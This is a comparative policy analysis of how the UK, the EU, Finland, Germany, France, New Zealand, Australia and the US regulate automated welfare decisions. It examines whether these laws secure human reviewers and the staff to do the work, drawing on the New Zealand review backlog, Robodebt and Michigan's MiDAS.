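In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, called for stronger rules. It argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. He adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and time to do so. An agency can grant permission in its instructions at no cost, but it has to pay for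 reviewers' time.

The committee asked the government to use its regulation-making powers to define meaningful involvement more strictly, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It also proposed a new oversight body that could order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the people affected, which would help claimants who can't afford a judicial review. The existing data protection regulator, however, told the committee that the privacy problems of AI were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

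### Bank checks and an independent reviewer

Under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, computers find cases and people make the decisions. DWP can require banks to search for accounts that meet criteria it sets and receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, which goes to people whose illness or disability limits their work. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) gives savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit, as an example of a criterion. The bank sends back the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria. It must not send a list of transactions.

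Before DWP uses this information to suspend a payment or change an award, it must by law consider all the relevant information it holds. In the code, DWP also promises that its staff will always decide any outcome that may affect a benefit. An official therefore has to review the case before the money stops, a step missing from New Zealand's yearly reviews.

The code's promise has less force than a clause in the act, because a breach of the code doesn't in itself make DWP liable, although a court can take the code into account. But DWP can't quietly rewrite the code the way it rewrote its data guidance in 2023. It must consult the public on a substantial revision and put the new version before Parliament.

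Suppose Dana has £17,000 in a British account, and £3,000 of it belongs to her mother. Her bank would report the account. The official would have to consider everything DWP knows about Dana, but DWP might not know about her mother's money. Ruby Sullivan points out in *Benefits and banks*, written for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that the act doesn't require DWP to make further enquiries. Under the code, acting on the data "may" involve contacting the claimant. DWP says it won't suspend a payment until it has considered the case under its usual practices, which take hardship into account.

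If an official suspended Dana's payment, she could ask DWP to restart it or seek a judicial review, but she couldn't appeal to a tribunal until DWP decided that she wasn't entitled to the money. Sullivan writes that the charity regularly hears of long suspensions. So the law provides a person to decide on the suspension and a tribunal after the entitlement decision, but Dana would have no income in between.

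The act requires an independent person or body to review the bank checks every year. The reviewer must consider whether DWP and the banks have followed the law and the code, and whether the checks help to find wrong payments. DWP has to supply any relevant information the reviewer requests, and the report goes to Parliament and the public. The reviewer also gets "appropriate secretariat support", a rare commitment to staff a check, though with no set number of staff. DWP won't give the reviewer uncontrolled access to its systems, so a reviewer who wanted to sample cases would have to ask DWP for them.

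Sullivan reports that the reviewer will not assess DWP's ordinary processes, where an official would overlook Dana's mother's money. That restriction may be less firm than it sounds, because the reviewer may consider matters beyond compliance with the code. The reviewer must also check compliance itself, and the code promises that staff make every decision. A determined reviewer could ask for the records of 300 suspensions and find out how long officials spent on each.

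DWP plans to trial the scheme with a few banks and work out how many staff it needs before expanding it. This is a sensible order, and few of the other laws have produced a similar plan. DWP's factsheet on the bill forecast that the checks would find 50,000 to 100,000 overpayments a year and save about £500 million a year once fully running, but gave no staffing figure. If half of the accounts that banks reported were in order, and an official spent an hour on each report, the work would need roughly 65 to 135 full-time staff. Both assumptions are guesses that the trial should replace with real figures.

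In June 2025 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have given claimants a stronger guarantee. Under it, no decision to recover an overpayment with the help of an automated system would have been valid without "meaningful and documented human oversight", as Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* (2025) shows. The requirement for documents would have given claimants a way to prove that a check was missing. The act contains no such section.

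### The European Union

In the EU the original Article 22 still applies. A significant decision about someone can be based solely on automated processing only if she consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. Welfare agencies generally rely on the last exception, Article 22(2)(b), which requires the authorising law to include suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Maximilien Lanna sets out the wording in the French part of *Case 1* (2026), in which legal scholars compare how different legal systems would treat an online refusal of a bonus. The safeguards include human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

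This requirement applies to rules-based systems as well as risk-scoring ones. An EU country that enacted something like Australia's section 6A would also have to put safeguards in law, so a standard that the department could rewrite by itself would probably not be enough. But the regulation lets each country decide how to staff those safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the loophole for decisions that a person signs. In 2023 it ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on in deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow might count as an automated decision, even if a person signs the letter. The case did not involve a welfare agency, and the ruling does not bind British courts because it was made after Britain left the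 EU.

An earlier ruling by the same court, on the automated analysis of communications data by security services, required "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before the authorities took any measure against a person. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU part of the same comparison, cites the ruling when discussing the refused bonus, but notes that the court hasn't dealt directly with a case of that kind. If the court extended the requirement to benefits, an official would have to look at every suspension before it took effect, which would help claimants more than the later ruling does.

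Regulators can enforce Article 22 without waiting for a claimant to sue. The National Law Review reports that, after 171 people complained, one European data protection authority fined an online platform that had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without human assessment. The company can still appeal. These authorities can also audit public agencies, but the regulation doesn't require them to audit any particular benefits system.

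The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, contains the most detailed rules on the overseers. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, these people must be able, among other things, to stay aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop the system's output. Before using the system for the first time, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe the oversight arrangements in that assessment.

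Under these rules the agency must provide overseers who are trained and have the power to change the result. The "necessary support" it gives them could well include time. However, the act sets no minimum time or number of people for benefits, and Article 26 preserves the agency's freedom to organise its own resources. The act also doesn't require anyone to check each decision, so an agency might argue that one trained official watching the overall results of 100,000 cases was enough.

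The same act does set a minimum number of checkers for most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for benefits could have required one competent person to confirm each refusal or suspension.

The act will miss most automated welfare decisions. Its introductory recitals exclude from the definition of AI any system that only carries out rules written by people, so the program that counted Dana's wages twice would fall outside it. For the benefits systems the act does cover, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, instead of August 2026 as originally planned. The act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already on the market into line. Most companies that sell high-risk benefits systems will assess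 their own compliance, so the act doesn't provide a routine outside audit either.

In the meantime, claimants rely on Article 22 and on human rights law, which a Dutch court used in 2020 to stop SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

### Finland

In 2023 Finland's parliament passed a general law on automated decisions by public bodies. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, describe how it came about. The parliamentary ombudsman and the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had found serious problems with how agencies were already automating decisions, especially over who would answer for mistakes. The Finnish constitution makes civil servants individually liable for what they do in office. The tax administration had assigned that liability to "process owners", managers responsible for a whole automated process, and the ombudsman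 found this too indirect. New Zealand's Business Owners, who accept the risks of each welfare program, have a similar role.

The law lets a computer decide a case only if nothing in the case requires individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. Only rules-based systems may make fully automated decisions. Officials can still use machine learning for help, so a risk score could determine whose file an official opens.

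In Finland, an official would have to judge Dana's reason for resigning, and a program could do the rest. The rule requires a human decision where human judgement is useful, without slowing the calculations.

It protects her less well when the law leaves no room for judgement. If parliament required payments to stop whenever someone missed a deadline, a program could apply that rule to Dana, even though her reason for missing it might deserve consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues report a related worry among Finnish researchers, that agencies have some freedom to decide which cases count as routine and that designers may build judgements into rules that look neutral.

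If Dana asks for an internal review, a person must carry it out, with very few exceptions in areas such as tax. She can usually then go to court. Before the agency uses the program, it must document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, and show how it has prevented unlawful discrimination. It must test the program, monitor the quality of the results and record who is responsible for each task. Public-sector employees who do this work without being civil servants carry criminal liability similar to that of civil servants.

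These rules make Finland the clearest exception to the claimed pattern. They make named people answerable for a program, so a manager can't blame the software, and those people have a personal reason to test it properly. But liability doesn't give officials more time. The agency has to provide the staff for individual decisions, reviews and quality control, and the provisions that Mäntylä and colleagues describe don't specify how many.

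Another Finnish rule may do more than the automation law to secure staff. An agency has seven working days to decide an application for social assistance. A program can't lawfully decide a claim that needs individual consideration, so the agency needs enough officials to decide those claims on time. A deadline can also make officials hurry, so it would work better alongside a check on the quality of their decisions.

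### Germany

Germany's special rule for social benefits, section 31a of Social Code Book X, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant provides, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up.

Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits full automation only where the official would have no discretion. Section 31a has no such limit. It permits full automation unless something in the case gives the agency a reason to involve an official, and the agency is the first to judge whether there is one.

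The duty to consider a claimant's own facts could help Dana a great deal. If she wrote on her renewal form that her employer had reported four weeks' pay as two weeks' pay, a program that read only the wage figure would miss it. The agency couldn't lawfully ignore her note, and in practice someone would probably have to read it. The form therefore needs a space for comments, and the program has to send any claim that uses it to a person. The duty doesn't help a claimant who sends no reply, because she has provided no facts to consider.

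A claimant who disagrees can object to the agency and then go to court. Unlike the Finnish and French rules, Section 31a doesn't require a person to decide the objection, so the guarantee of human intervention comes from Article 22 of the EU regulation. The agency has to supply the officials in every case, and the section contains nothing about their number, training or budget.

### France

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which decides whether laws are constitutional, considered a data protection bill that let public bodies base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm. The Council upheld the provision because of its safeguards (decision 2018-765 DC). It added that an agency must control a program well enough to explain in detail how the program treated the person concerned. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on a program that revises its own rules without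 the agency's control and approval.

French law requires an official to take part in a decision if the program can't be explained, if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, or if someone has asked the agency to reconsider. A disability claim that depends on a medical report would therefore normally need an official's involvement in France, whereas Britain would allow automation if a law authorised it and the public interest was substantial enough.

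The agency must also tell people that it used an algorithm and how to get the rules. On request, it must explain which data the program used and how it weighted them. Agencies with more than 50 staff must publish the main rules of the programs they use for individual decisions. Since July 2020, a decision without the required notice has been void, as Lanna explains in *Case 1*. Under Australia's disability act, by contrast, a decision remains valid even if nobody told the participant that a computer made it.

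This gives a French agency a strong reason to send the notice, but not the same reason to employ reviewers. If an agency doesn't answer an internal appeal within two months, French law generally treats the silence as a refusal, and the claimant can go to court. An agency with too few reviewers could therefore let an appeal like Dana's lapse without an algorithm rejecting it or a person reading it.

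Asking for a person to decide can also mean a longer wait. In Hungary an agency must make an automated decision within 24 hours. A claimant who disagrees with the result has five days to request the full procedure, which can take 60 days, according to Mäntylä and colleagues. A claimant with an urgent need might accept a wrong amount rather than wait two months for the right one.

### The laws compared

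The table applies the six questions to these laws and to the two from New Zealand and Australia. Some of the checks come from a code, a departmental standard or the general law on appeals, any of which an agency or parliament could change separately. The last column covers only the automation rules, not agencies' ordinary budgets.

| Law | Which decisions may a computer make? | Must a person look first? | Can a reviewer replace the result? | Appeal outside the agency? | Independent audit? | Staff or money named? |
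|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, welfare | Nearly all | No | Yes, after a challenge, under the Standard | Yes | No | Standard requires agreed resources for monitoring |
| Australia, disability scheme | Some decisions on claims, payments and grouping of supports | Only for claims outside the published rules | Yes, on review; otherwise the chief executive alone | Yes, if the decision already carried one | One review in 2029, with automation not on its list | No |
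| Britain, UK GDPR | Most, with limits where health data are used | No | Yes, through benefit law | Yes, but not against suspensions | Regulator may audit | No |
| Britain, bank checks | None; the data prompt enquiries | Yes, under the code | Yes, through benefit law | Yes, but not against suspensions | Yearly review, not covering ordinary benefit processes | Secretariat for the reviewer |
| EU, GDPR | Those that a law authorises with safeguards | No | Human intervention on request | Right to contest; national law sets the route | Regulator may audit | No |
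| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | Gives no power to automate | No | Overseers must be able to override | Adds none | Regulator may investigate | Trained overseers, no number |
| Finland | Rules-based decisions that need no individual judgement | Yes, where judgement is needed | Yes, by a person | Usually | Agency's own quality control | Named responsible people, no number |
| Germany, section 31a | Those that give no reason to involve an official | Yes, where there is a reason | Yes, on objection | Yes | None in section 31a | No |
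| France | Those without sensitive data, by programs the agency can explain | Yes, for the rest | Yes, by a person, unless the agency lets the appeal lapse | Yes | None in these rules | No |

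## Whether money for staff comes with the law

Few of the laws in the table name any staff or money for checking, but an agency can still get both through its budget. New Zealand's official papers show that its yearly benefit reviews, which began in March 2026, came with money for staff. But the ministry badly underestimated the work, and it stopped payments to thousands of people who had replied on time. The United States is about to begin a much larger set of checks in Medicaid.

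### What New Zealand budgeted for

In November 2024, Ministry of Social Development officials briefed the minister, Louise Upston, for a budget meeting. According to their briefing, *Budget 2025 update and bilateral advice* (2024), the planned changes to the ministry's automated processes would cut benefit spending by about NZ$163 million over five years but increase demand on frontline staff. Without extra money, the ministry would have to take people off priority work. Officials proposed paying for the computers and staff out of the savings.

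Two months later, in the impact statement for the yearly reviews, the Ministry of Social Development estimated initial costs of NZ$7.6 million for staff, more than the NZ$5.3 million for computers. It expected to save NZ$238 million in benefits over five years by reviewing about 225,000 more people. It gave no separate sum for audit, including the compliance reviews that its own Standard requires.

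The money for staff looks adequate if the ministry's forecast was right. The ministry expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, which an official would then have to process. If an official costs NZ$100,000 a year and the NZ$7.6 million covers one year, it would pay for about 75 people. If all 332,000 people under review replied, those 75 could spend an hour on each of the roughly 110,000 replies that reported a change.

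In fact, about 80% of replies reported a change, which would have left the same 75 officials only 25 minutes for each one. If each took an hour, the ministry would have needed about 177 people.

The government included the whole automation package in its May 2025 budget. The Ministry of Social Development forecast NZ$158 million in net savings over five years and NZ$8.3 million in capital spending. It expected almost no savings in the first two years, then NZ$21 million, NZ$53 million and NZ$84 million in the next three. The disclosure statement on the New Zealand Legislation website attributes only about NZ$20.5 million of the total savings to the 2026 act, so most of the rest depends on the yearly reviews.

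Because these figures are net, they don't show how much the ministry finally received for staff. When an official catches a wrongful suspension, her salary and the payment she restores both reduce the net saving, so her work looks like a loss in a budget that reports only the net figure.

Officials had plans for some of the savings before the reviews began. The Ministry of Social Development's February 2025 briefing, *Budget 2025* (2025), proposed spending NZ$40 million of them over four years, nearly all on parenting programmes, with small sums for school breakfasts and waterproof jackets. Money spent on these could not also pay for reviewers. The briefing also warned that the ministry had limited capacity to carry out savings measures, and proposed introducing them in stages even though this would reduce the total saved.

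In the briefing, officials also suggested increasing "integrity checks" on payments, a manual process that the ministry could expand at once. They expected these checks to save money by the following financial year. So they saw a use for more human checking, at least for finding people who were paid too much.

### What happened to staff numbers

While the ministry was planning the reviews, the government was asking it to cut baseline spending. The target was 6.5%, or NZ$119.4 million a year, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's independent rapid review* (2024). The cuts were supposed to focus on the back office and spare frontline services.

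The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Social Development lost more than 700 roles, almost a tenth of its workforce. This is a union's count, and it doesn't show how many people in those roles handled reviews or could have done so. The ministry's *MSD annual report 2025* (2025) mentions new investment in frontline staff, but describes it as a way to get more people into work.

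A cut that spares front-line staff can still make a new law harder to run, because the people who forecast workloads, test software and check draft legislation usually work in the back office. The ministry made mistakes in both forecasting workloads and checking draft legislation.

### A missing exception in the law

Parliament passed the Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025 under urgency, and the ministry did not consult the public on it. By September 2026 the ministry had carried out about 137,000 reviews. It had wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. The suspensions fall into two groups with different causes.

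The first group lost their Winter Energy Payment because of a drafting mistake. The ministry never intended to stop this payment when a pensioner missed a review, but nobody wrote the exception into the act. The program therefore suspended it for 16,270 people on a state or veteran's pension, as the law required. The most any of them missed was NZ$468.21.

Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that a staff member asked about these suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter's payments began. Over the next three months, other staff, claimants and MPs' offices asked too. The ministry kept replying that the system was working as the legislation intended, an answer its review later called "technically correct". It treated each query as an isolated case, and senior managers didn't hear about the problem until 13 August.

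More money for reviewers would not have prevented this mistake, because an official who compared each suspension with the act would have found that the program had applied it correctly.

### Replies that nobody had processed

The second group lost money because the ministry didn't process their replies in time. They included 2,460 people on main benefits, who were owed an average of NZ$390, and 11,990 on top-up payments, who were owed an average of NZ$140, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Some people are in both counts. If each person had one review, the ministry wrongly suspended payments in roughly one review out of ten.

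Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner, handed in his documents at a Work and Income office on 21 July, a week before his deadline. But the ministry hadn't processed them, so on 28 July it stopped his Disability Allowance. It also stopped his Winter Energy Payment because of the missing exception. His fortnightly income fell by about NZ$200, which he told reporters was "a week's groceries", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. The ministry paid him back the following week.

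The act did not require the suspension of Evison's allowance. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), describes a duty to stop a benefit when someone does "not respond" by the set date. Evison had responded. In August a manager told reporters that staff had not fully processed some replies before their expiry date, according to the Otago Daily Times. The program seems to have checked whether an official had finished processing a reply, although the legal test was whether the person had sent one.

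The ministry had expected most people to reply online and most online replies to need little or no staff time. Only about 46% of replies were online. The rest were mostly on paper, which officials have to handle, and officials had to assess about 80% of all reviews. The ministry had told its minister in 2024 that it needed extra staff, but its plan still depended on computers doing most of the work.

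Automation then added to the backlog. A program warned people that their payments would stop, and many of them contacted the ministry, which took up the time of staff who were already behind. A software update had also disrupted the emails telling people that they had a letter waiting online, so some didn't know that the ministry wanted anything from them.

Counting the damage took more staff time, because the ministry's records didn't show why each payment had stopped. Staff had to go through 51,000 files one by one. At ten minutes a file, that would take 8,500 hours, or a year's work for nearly six people.

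The ministry has apologised and paid the arrears, but it says the law doesn't allow it to pay compensation. Some people lost nothing, because staff fixed the problem before their next payment was due. Others got their money back too late to pay the bill it was meant for. The Otago Daily Times article *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* later suggested that the ministry's count might be incomplete.

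### How a small shortage makes everyone late

In New Zealand the program suspended payments on a fixed date, but an official had to deal with many of the replies before then. If there are slightly too few staff, this arrangement works well for months and then fails for almost everyone.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 replies a week that need an official, and each takes 20 minutes. It needs 100 officials but has 80, who can process 8,000, so the queue grows by 2,000 replies a week. People have four weeks to reply before a program stops their payment, and staff work through the replies in the order they arrive.

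| End of week | Replies waiting | Wait for a new reply | Who loses a payment despite replying in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 1 week | People who reply in the last week |
| 8 | 16,000 | 2 weeks | People who reply in the last two weeks |
| 12 | 24,000 | 3 weeks | People who reply in the last three weeks |
| 16 | 32,000 | 4 weeks | Nearly everyone |
| 20 | 40,000 | 5 weeks | Everyone |

Until week 16, officials process a reply in time if the person sends it on the day the letter arrives. After that, even these replies are processed too late, and each week the program stops payments to all 10,000 people whose deadlines fall in that week. This happens even though the agency is short of only a fifth of the staff it needs and officials still process 8,000 replies a week, because the deadlines for those replies have already passed.

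If the managers told staff to start with the newest replies, about 8,000 people a week would get an answer in time, but the other 2,000 and the people already in the queue would wait indefinitely.

Hiring helps if the agency starts early. If recruiting and training take 12 weeks, an agency that advertises 20 jobs in week 4 will have its new officials in week 16, just soon enough to protect people who reply at once. But 32,000 replies will still be waiting, so anyone who takes more than a few days to reply will lose money until the agency brings in more people to clear the backlog. In week 4 a new reply waits only a week, and a manager could easily mistake that delay for a temporary start-up problem.

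A cheaper safeguard is for the program to suspend only people who haven't replied and keep paying everyone whose reply is waiting for an official. Online forms record the date of a reply automatically. If staff had to log the 54% of New Zealand's replies that didn't come in digitally, at a minute each, the work would take about 3,000 hours a year, or two full-time staff. When the agency was short of staff, the government would overpay a few people in the queue who were no longer entitled to their money. The agency might then ask for it back, which is hard on people who have already spent it. But they would at least have been paid while they waited, and most other people in the queue would owe nothing.

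According to Waatea, the ministry's review recommended writing the Winter Energy Payment exception into the law, improving quality checks between policy and legislation, monitoring complaints and emerging risks better after a launch, and having someone independent challenge the forecasts before a major change. Waatea's list doesn't include a rule that stops the clock. An independent challenge might have led the ministry to question its one-third figure, but a forecast for a new process can be wrong even after a careful challenge, and the rule would protect people when that happens.

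### Whether the job cuts were to blame

The union said the errors "would not have happened" without the job cuts. The Ministry of Social Development said it had underestimated the work. Both could partly explain the backlog. If 80% of replies needed an official instead of a third, the ministry had about 2.4 times as much of this work as it had planned for, which would have strained it even at its old size. But with 700 more people, it could more easily have moved some to the queue.

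The ministry eventually put more staff on the reviews and cleared the backlog in mid-August, so it could find the staff once it knew about the problem. This suggests that the cuts didn't make the backlog unavoidable, though it doesn't show what other work the ministry put aside.

The ministry expects the checks to need less staff time after the first year, because its records will be more up to date. This is probably partly right, since many people had never had these payments reviewed. But rents and disability costs change every year, and the 2026 act has since brought more benefits into the reviews. The high number of changes supports the ministry's case for checking people's circumstances regularly, because it suggests many of its records were out of date. Some of those changes would have entitled people to more money.

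### Medicaid's work requirements

The American budget law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, also combines automatic checks with deadlines. By 1 January 2027, states that cover certain low-income adults aged 19 to 64 under Medicaid must require them to show that they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. These adults can also qualify by studying at least half-time or by earning US$580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children aged 13 or under, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt.

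Under section 71119 of the act, a state must first try to verify all this from reliable data it already has, such as payroll records and records of medical treatment. It should ask the person for more information only when it has to. This helps someone with a steady job, who may never have to send anything. But a woman who volunteers at a food bank, or a man kept from working by a bad back he hasn't seen a doctor about, will have to send evidence, and in many cases an official will have to read it.

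If the state can't verify that someone qualifies, it must send a notice, allow 30 days for a reply, and keep covering anyone already enrolled during that time. Before it removes anyone, it must check whether they qualify for Medicaid on other grounds and offer them a hearing. These steps protect people better than New Zealand's suspension on the review date, but the section doesn't require a human to take them.

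The section allows a state to end someone's cover if she has made no "satisfactory showing" that she meets the requirement or is exempt. Suppose Dana lives in one of these states and uploads her payslips on day 10, but nobody opens them by day 30. She could argue that uploading them was a satisfactory showing. A program that counts only documents an official has approved would treat her as if she had sent nothing, which is close to what happened to Evison. The same budget law also requires states to renew this group's cover every six months from 2027, instead of the usual once a year, so documents will arrive more often.

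The act provides US$200 million for states in the 2026 financial year. Half is split equally, giving each state about US$2 million, and half is divided according to how many people the requirement covers in each state. The money is for setting up the systems states need to determine who is eligible. The federal health department gets another US$200 million to carry out this section of the act. The act doesn't reserve either sum for reviewers, hearings or audits. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the work requirements to reduce federal spending by about US$326 billion over ten years and to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034.

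A hypothetical state with 500,000 people under the requirement, a fortieth of the national total, would receive a grant of about US$4.5 million. If its computers could verify 80% of these people, the other 100,000 would send documents twice a year. At 20 minutes a set, officials would spend about 67,000 hours a year reviewing them. That is the work of 44 full-time staff, who would cost about US$3.6 million at US$80,000 each. The grant is mainly for computers, but if the state spent all of it on reviewers, it could pay them for 15 months.

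Medicaid has another source of money for staff. Under longstanding rules, the federal government pays 75% of the cost of many of the state employees who decide whether people are eligible. The invented state could therefore hire its 44 officials for about US$900,000 a year of its own money. This is the nearest thing to a law that funds reviewers in either country. It is better designed than a fixed grant because the federal contribution rises with the number of staff, so it would grow if four-fifths of people turned out to need an official instead of one-fifth. But a state has to find the remaining quarter and decide to hire the people. The rule also covers eligibility work in general and does not require anyone to check a computer's refusals.

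States could start before the deadline, and Nebraska announced it would begin on 1 May 2026. The act gave the federal government until June 2026 to issue detailed rules, which could leave other states as little as seven months to finish their systems. A state that isn't ready but is making a good-faith effort can ask the federal health secretary for more time, until the end of 2028 at the latest. As of early December 2026, the national deadline is almost four weeks away, so there can't yet be a nationwide count of people who lost their cover while their documents waited in a queue.

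### How far two cases go

New Zealand's ministry asked for staff from the beginning and estimated their cost, which contradicts the simple claim that laws automate welfare decisions and leave out the staff. The case better supports a narrower claim, that an agency which expects a computer to do most of the work will budget for too few people to do the rest. It is too early to tell whether this is true of the American law, which has a budget but few results.

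Two cases are also too few to show how common the problem is. New Zealand's failure is well documented because it was large enough to force a public review, and a ministry that forecast its workload correctly would have had no reason to publish one. Both laws make large numbers of people prove again that they qualify, and both governments expected to save money. An agency that automates granting a payment may have a very different staffing problem. New Zealand's child support reform, for example, was planned with extra permanent staff.

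A fair estimate would require recording the staff forecast in the impact statement for every bill that automated welfare decisions in several countries over, say, ten years, before looking at which systems had failed. For now, the backlog calculation is the most widely applicable part of New Zealand's experience, because it holds for any agency that stops payments on a fixed date and has too few people to read the replies.

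## Whether missing human checks caused the known failures

New Zealand's ministry cut off people who had replied on time because too few officials were reading the replies. In public debate, people usually explain the larger failures more simply, saying that a computer made decisions and nobody checked them. The lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the key message of the Royal Commission into Robodebt's 2023 report as "There should have been a human in the loop", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

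Missing human checks explain the known failures only if officials would have seen the mistakes and had the power to stop them. That explanation also groups together systems that had a legal basis and systems that didn't. Schemes that broke the law are poor evidence of what happens when a legislature authorizes a computer to make decisions.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's benefits agency used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The agency's program spread the total evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. It divided a full year's income by 26, as ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains.

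Suppose Dana earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She reported her income correctly throughout.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Dana earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
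| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit the averaged income would allow | Not claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

The apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, although Dana owes nothing. Averaging works for people whose pay hardly changes, but many people claim benefits because their pay has changed.

The program then required Dana to explain the difference. If she couldn't, the estimate became a debt, and the government could collect it from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The scheme covered financial years back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from employers they had left long before.

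Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". By his account, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### Would reviewers have stopped Robodebt?

Before 2015, officials used the same tax records to pick out cases, then asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, asked the employer. They handled roughly 20,000 cases a year this way. At its peak in 2017, the automated scheme sent out 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

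An official with Dana's payslips would have cleared her in minutes. Getting the payslips would have taken longer, but the government could have afforded it. At three hours a person, checking all 433,000 people would have taken about 1.3 million hours, a year's work for about 870 officials. At A$100,000 each, the officials would have cost A$87 million, a twentieth of what the government claimed.

The real obstacle to checking the debts was that accurate checks would have removed most of them. The scheme began as a budget measure, and the government promoted it as a way to claw back A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. As with New Zealand's yearly reviews, careful checking would have appeared as a loss in a budget that counted only net savings.

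Having a person involved did not prevent the errors either. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, lists a manual programme as the scheme's first version. Officials in that programme also averaged people's incomes when payslips were missing, so they made the same errors, but more slowly. Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was raising false debts, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

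According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" and found that its coded rules would stay in place until people changed them. Case reviewers who could cancel Dana's debt but not change the rule would have had to keep cancelling debts like it. The scheme needed somebody with the authority to switch it off. Managers and ministers had that authority but kept the scheme going despite legal advice and repeated tribunal rulings against averaging.

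Robodebt is also a poor example of a legislature authorising automated decisions. Section 6A covered only decisions that the department could lawfully make, and no law let anyone, human or computer, raise a debt from averaged income alone. Beach notes that the government has admitted this. These debts therefore had no legal basis whether or not a person checked them, which is why the Robodebt Royal Commission, in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), wanted every budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law.

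The Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens. The settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 adds A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, bringing the total to about A$1.1 billion. News reports often give A$2.4 billion, but that figure includes all the debts the government cancelled, more than half of which it had never collected.

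### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan provides the best evidence that a missing human check did harm. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a program that compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. When an employer gave only a three-month total, the program could spread it evenly over the weeks, the same error that Robodebt made when it began two years later.

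If the figures didn't match, the program sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account that asked, among other things, whether she had deliberately given false information. Many people had found work by then and no longer checked the account. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

Fraud requires intent, which neither a mismatch between two wage figures nor an unanswered message can establish. A fraud finding also had far more serious consequences than a correction. Under Michigan law, a claimant who had committed fraud had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. An overpayment of US$1,000 could therefore become a bill for US$5,000 before interest, which the state could take from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

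The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. A computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The 93% error rate that news reports usually quote comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 findings made by the computer alone.

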